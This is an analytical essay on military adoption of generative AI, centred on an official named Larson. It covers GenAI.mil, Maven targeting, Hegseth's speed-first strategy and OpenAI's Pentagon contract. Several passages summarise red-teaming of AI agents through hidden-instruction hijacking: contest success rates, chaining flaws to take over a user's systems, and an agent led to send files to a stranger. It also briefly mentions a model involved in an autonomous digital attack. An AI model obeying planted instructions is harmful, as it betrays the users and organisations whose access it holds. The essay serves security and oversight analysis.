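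Repeated attempts also helped the attackers, raising their average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so an average of 80% means that some cases were much harder to attack than others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both easy and very damaging, which can't be seen from the average.

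Newer models resist hijacking far better. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The research paper on the contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

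A failure rate of 0.5% would be excellent in a tool for drafting memos, but it is less reassuring against an enemy, since a foreign intelligence service can make 500 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts would give about a 92% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an alert security office might notice the first few dozen.

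Claude Opus 4.5 resisted hijacking best, but it hallucinated often in *HalluHard*. A buyer who tests for only one of these weaknesses may learn very little about the other.

### Larson at Billington, and why agents raise the stakes

Larson spoke about security on a panel at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington on 12 September 2025. The fullest account is DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025). He said that individuals had already taken up AI, and that the harder question in his job was how an institution adopts it. Institutional adoption required a partnership on infrastructure, data and security, and he thought security was key. He then asked what happens to security when AI stops being "something that you communicate with" and becomes part of a system that operates in the user's environment and "has its own controls and authorities".

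DefenseScoop printed no answer from Larson to this question. He later returned to the theme in a statement on OpenAI's partnership with the contractor Leidos, saying that government adoption "has to start with trust, security and mission relevance" (Wash100, 2026). He did not explain there or in his earlier remark how much security is enough.

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in its "authorities", the actions it is allowed to take. A hidden instruction can make a chatbot write a misleading paragraph, but an officer has at least a chance to catch it. The same instruction could make an agent with access to the officer's mail send files to a stranger before anyone checks its output. Human verification is already unreliable for long summaries, and with an agent it comes too late unless the agent must get approval before it acts.

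On the day of the panel, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent while testing it that summer. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

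The company deserves credit for the quick fix and for letting the government look. But CAISI reported what it found, whereas an enemy would have kept quiet and waited for a useful moment. The test also concerned a commercial product, and a military network would add more barriers and probably hold more valuable things to steal.

### Defenses, and the cost of holding back

Nobody has a complete defense against hidden instructions. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, called them a "frontier, unsolved security problem" in 2025. Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who sat on the Billington panel with Larson, guessed that the industry would solve it "within three-ish years". In December 2025, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *Malicious Use of Generative AI* that no current system was immune to misuse.

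Training agents on more examples of attacks, the obvious remedy, can leave them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated thousands of times.

Caspi advises accepting that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can reach. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a commercial model can see. Caspi compared a hijacked model in such a system to an insider who can't leave the room. This seems the soundest approach, because it limits the damage even from an attack that nobody foresaw. However, an agent with tight restrictions on what it can read and do saves little work.

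Some agencies have responded by waiting. The America First Policy Institute, which favors adoption, complains that many are delaying AI agents because the autonomy that makes them useful also makes them hard to control. The argument against such caution is that rivals may not wait. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who led the Pentagon's network agency, made a version of this argument at the Baltimore conference in 2023, the day before Martell spoke there. He said the high ground would go to those who could both use generative AI and protect against it. When reporters asked him the next day about Martell's fears, he said he was not scared of the technology. The CDAO took a similar position when it closed the task force and recommended that rapid pilots continue. OpenAI, which sells these tools, argued in its 2026 cybersecurity plan that their abilities will spread anyway, so defenders need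 them faster than attackers can adapt.

Good evidence supports the argument for using AI in network defense. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA told the Billington audience about a contest in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for 70 planted flaws. They found 54 and repaired 43, and also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. Finding and fixing a flaw took about 45 minutes and cost $152. A military that refused such help would leave flaws open to an enemy using AI to look for them.

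The argument is a much weaker reason to give agents broad authority over mail, files or orders. A rival that rushes to do this also becomes vulnerable to having its agents hijacked, perhaps more so, since CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than the leading American ones.

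## Does responsible AI speed up military adoption or hold it back?

Larson treats safeguards as part of adopting AI, whereas his former department has treated several of them as obstacles since January 2026. He made his case most fully in the Credo AI interview and in his keynote to government contractors, which he gave the month after the Pentagon issued its new AI strategy.

### What Larson means by justified confidence

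Credo AI's written summary of the interview puts only two phrases in quotation marks, "trust" and "justified confidence". According to the summary, Larson prefers the second and wants it to rest on rigorous evaluation, performance requirements for each workflow, and transparent data about how a model behaves. He advises leaders to start with a few meaningful workflows, learn through testing, and strengthen their organization before spreading AI across it. Credo AI may have stressed the parts of his answers that help sell its governance software.

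Justified confidence is trust that matches the evidence of how well a system performs, so a person can trust a system too little as well as too much. Suppose tests show that a tool finds 99% of the expired items in a supply list, while the clerk finds 95%. A unit would trust the tool too little if it refused to use it for this task out of general suspicion, and too much if it let the tool plan a convoy because of the same result.

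Larson did not coin the phrase "justified confidence." The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records a workshop held for the Army in September 2022. In an interview passage carried by Newsday, Martell also said that the military trains with a technology "until we develop a justified confidence" and knows when it might not work. Soldiers can learn a rifle's faults by firing it for years, but few language models stay in service that long, so Larson has good reason to ask for formal evaluation as well as experience.

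In a keynote covered by GovCon Wire, Larson said that agencies "can't just slap these" into sensitive work and warned against expecting a commercial model to perform as well and as safely in government as it does elsewhere. He added that the government can't deploy the tools without "meaningful feedback loops" to the teams that build them. In the reporter's paraphrase, he also said that the agencies making the best use of AI spend a large part of their budgets on trust and safety, but the article names no agencies and gives no amounts. Even if the pattern is real, good management might explain both the higher spending and the better use of AI.

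### From safeguards to adoption

Larson's quoted remarks do not amount to a full argument that safeguards help adoption, but they suggest one:

1. People do not come to rely on tools they distrust.
2. People who trust a tool more than it deserves act on its errors, and some of those errors cause serious failures.
3. Serious failures set adoption back.
4. Safeguards that bring trust into line with performance therefore make lasting adoption possible.

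Larson came close to stating the premise about distrust when he said, of OpenAI's partnership with Leidos, that government adoption has to start with trust. His preference for "justified confidence" implies that too much trust is dangerous. The argument also needs the premise that failures set adoption back, which is an addition, since he does not say it in his quoted remarks. He comes closest to the conclusion in the paraphrased remark about budgets.

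Even if every premise is true, evidence increases trust only in tools that are better than people believe. If a tool is worse than its reputation, honest testing will and should reduce its use. Responsible AI would then speed up the adoption of some tools and hold back others, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to talk about the tools it speeds up.

### GenAI.mil and the order to use AI

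The Pentagon's launch of GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 was a rough test of the premise about distrust. The website offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, to the department's whole workforce. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to the official news report *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). The tool included reminders to double-check its output, and the department offered online training.

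Many users were wary of GenAI.mil. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), a senior Army official recalled that colleagues who saw the pop-up announcement wondered if someone had hacked their computers. About a week after the launch, sources said they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide, so the online course was either thin or poorly advertised. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the platform until he was told which workflows it was for. But an infantry corporal used it to write standard procedures for his company and won praise from his superiors, though he warned that users must check the facts.

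One defense official objected that Gemini drew by default on stored web pages, which he called "catastrophic for accuracy". That seems too strong, since looking things up usually makes a model more reliable. His better point was that an untrained user would not know the setting existed or why it mattered for work that needs verified sources.

Use grew quickly anyway. The Pentagon counted 1.1 million unique users in about two months, DefenseScoop reported. Daily users reached 1.5 million by June 2026, up from 80,000 at launch, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a further rise in September. The Next Web credits the growth to the addition of Gemini and to clearer rules on use. But Gemini had been available since the first day, so the clearer rules are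 a more plausible explanation, along with the repeated orders from leadership.

Distrust clearly did not prevent mass use in an organization that can order people to log in. But using a tool is different from relying on it, and a clerk can satisfy Hegseth by having Gemini polish an email. The Air Force leader's refusal partly supports Larson, because the leader wanted clear rules, a safeguard that is easy to provide. The premise probably holds best for important tasks, where an officer must answer for the result and can easily find a reason to do the work by hand.

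### The Iran campaign

When the United States began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, it used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the project Larson once ran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Task Force Lima, by contrast, had concentrated on low-risk office work.

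Critics quoted by Tech Brew fear that human oversight of such targeting is becoming a rubber stamp. The pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, is not enough to prove them right. If a proper review took ten minutes, seven officers working around the clock could review them all, and staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war. To show whether the reviews were real, the Pentagon would have to publish how many reviewers there were, what they could see and how often they rejected a target.

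On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them pupils. Many people suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the software used to develop targets.

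These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had still released no findings five months later, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. If they are right, the officials trusted old data and overrode a safeguard that had worked, so the strike is poor evidence for the premise that excessive trust in a model causes failures. No one has shown that Claude invented anything. An alert can prevent a strike only if someone has the time and authority to stop it.

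There is less support for the premise that failures set adoption back. Use of GenAI.mil rose throughout the months after the Minab strike. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in August, only weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. Neither case is a perfect test, because officials may have seen the strike as a human failure, and an office worker has no personal reason to give up a chatbot over either event. A political reaction could still come later, but so far adoption has continued without a visible setback.

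If failures reliably slowed adoption, even an official who cared only about speed would want to prevent them. Otherwise, the case for safeguards has to rest on the harm failures cause, including harm to people who never chose to rely on the system.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth made the opposing case in an AI strategy he sent to senior leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth did not estimate either risk.

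Hegseth's argument is roughly that commercial models improve so fast that one the department takes a year to approve will be out of date when it arrives. He also argues that troops learn what a model is good for by using it and that their feedback improves the next version, so a rival that goes through this cycle faster will pull ahead. He therefore wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove blockers. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks".

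Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has argued that the department historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. He may well be right about office work, where mistakes usually do little harm and a person can correct them. Larson's call for feedback loops has much in common with this part of the strategy. He also wants users to learn by doing, but he would start with a few workflows and test them before expanding, whereas Hegseth wanted to give the tools to three million people at once.

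The strategy is much less convincing about weapons, because Hegseth applied the same approach to everything. One of its seven lead projects develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An author can learn from a bad draft with little harm done, but learning from a bad strike does not help its victims.

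The measures of success are also a concern for anyone who wants confidence in these tools to be justified. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment and said that future funding would depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". An order from the secretary increases usage whether or not a tool gives correct answers. Mission impact could correct for this, but only if someone measures errors as well as output.

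Hegseth also changed what "responsible AI" means. Under that heading, he asked for models free of ideological "tuning" and of company policies that limit lawful military use, and he ordered contracts to permit "any lawful use". His demand for "objectively truthful responses" overlaps a little with efforts to reduce hallucination, but a model with no political bias can still make up facts, such as the depth of a harbor.

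Testing slowed adoption. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and it went live on 31 August, after what Defense One described as months of security testing. xAI's Grok was added at the same time. If testing caused most of the delay, it held ChatGPT back by more than half a year, but the harm was probably small because the workforce could use Gemini in the meantime. Having several suppliers makes careful testing of each one less disruptive. It also lets users ask for a "second and third opinion", as Lopez pointed out in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, though different models can make the same mistake.

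Anthropic's experience is harder to reconcile with Larson's view that responsible AI speeds up adoption. The company wanted contractual limits that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the dispute ended the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, so a safeguard did hold back adoption for one supplier. However, that safeguard would have limited what the customer could do with the product, whereas Larson's remarks on justified confidence concern testing whether a product works.

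### OpenAI's limits and who can check them

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, for use on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal, and Fortune (2026) also mentions Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, in its account of the talks. Larson does not describe any role in the negotiations in his published remarks, and his title is not evidence of one.

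OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The company runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that these measures protect the red lines better than a written policy alone.

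The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes", and its bar on the system independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract holds the government to today's laws and policies even if it later changes them. The clause on testing weapons supports this reading because it cites a dated directive, but the wording on human control has no date. Whether today's policies still bind the government matters in practice because Hegseth's new board can waive requirements that are not in statute.

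On 2 March, OpenAI added a promise that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement, but another of The Intercept's sources doubted that the contract contained such a requirement.

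Outsiders can't settle the point without the full contract and some record of how the military uses the models. OpenAI said in February that it could "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but in its July National Security Principles it accepted that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. Both statements could be true if they refer to different systems, but the limits on visibility make the promise of verification less reassuring.

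OpenAI's principles are more candid than most corporate documents of this kind. OpenAI wrote that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess it. The same weaknesses limit human verification of ordinary summaries. Yet OpenAI did not rule out targeting. Under the principles, people need not approve every action if they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of such systems but does not state how reliable they must be.

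Critics can reasonably reply that this vocabulary makes it easier to deploy a system before it is ready. A phrase like "appropriate human judgment" reassures the public and the buyer without anyone having to define it, and when something goes wrong, the human who was supposed to be judging gets the blame. A remark Baker made in April supports their case. The military had already used a language model to choose targets when she said that "we're going to have to educate a generation" of analysts and service members to keep applying such judgment (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*, 2026).

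The criticism is weaker against Larson's own proposals, because anyone with access could check whether a workflow has a performance requirement and whether the model meets it. But his standard also calls for transparent data, and the public has almost none about classified uses. Because secrecy is normal in defense, the checking would realistically fall to inspectors and members of Congress. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers official oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products, and the findings would stay with authorized officials. This could help, but the sum is small compared with the company's 2025 Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and the overseers would partly depend on a company whose products they oversee.

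### From buyer to seller

Between 2023 and 2026, Larson's focus shifted from whether generative AI was useful to whether customers were ready for it. In 2023, as a buyer, he called its benefits unproved. In his 2026 keynote, he said there was "a gap between what AI can do and how people use it", and that it was growing. He complained that officials still asked about the tasks of 2022, such as drafting emails and summarizing reports, and that few had the computing infrastructure to run agents.

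Improvements in the models could explain much of this. They hallucinate less and can now finish long tasks that no model could in 2023. An early user's review in DefenseScoop also supports Larson's point about infrastructure. Agents on GenAI.mil could read public sources and uploaded files but not a user's email or shared folders, so they fell well short of the "autonomous staff officer" that many had hoped for. That restriction also prevents a hijacked agent from leaking a user's email, a benefit Larson did not mention in his quoted remarks.

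It is less clear that the gap is growing, because Larson offered no measure of it. The number of people using AI at the Pentagon rose enormously in 2026, but the difficulty of the tasks they give it may not have kept pace. Larson's own company, OpenAI, contributed to any such lag. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month as his keynote, lists summarizing policy documents, drafting contract materials and generating internal reports among the main uses.

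Some evidence of benefits has also emerged since 2023. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT saved state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot program about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. This is a large saving, but the figure comes from the seller and does not show how much time the employees spent checking the output. It also comes from civilian office work, so it does little to prove the value of agents in military operations, where Larson thinks the unused potential lies.

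Larson has a commercial interest in more ambitious use, since it brings more revenue to the business he runs. The link became more direct in September 2026, when OpenAI's federal deal moved to charging by consumption, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). Agencies pay no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and get half off their usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Under those terms, an employee who runs agents all day brings in much more revenue than one who only polishes emails. The Pentagon's terms for GenAI.mil may differ.

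Even Larson's cautions can serve this interest. Feedback loops between government and developers would bring OpenAI closer to its customer, and strict safety requirements favor large suppliers that can afford to meet them. Arkenstone Defense, on whose board he sits, also has more to sell when those requirements are strict. This does not make the advice wrong, and a buyer with no stake in OpenAI would also want feedback from users and money for testing.

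There is also no sign that hopes of a job at OpenAI shaped Larson's decisions in office, since he went to Anduril first and joined OpenAI 17 months after leaving the Pentagon. Such moves are common. Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, for example, became an adviser to OpenAI in November 2026.

Larson would probably sound more optimistic in 2026 whether the cause was better models or his new employer, so his change in tone doesn't favor either explanation. A remark that went against his company's interests would be more informative. OpenAI wrote in its principles that working with governments should help show where AI is still too unreliable to use. Larson could name a military workflow for which OpenAI's current models are too unreliable, and publish the error rate that led him to that conclusion.
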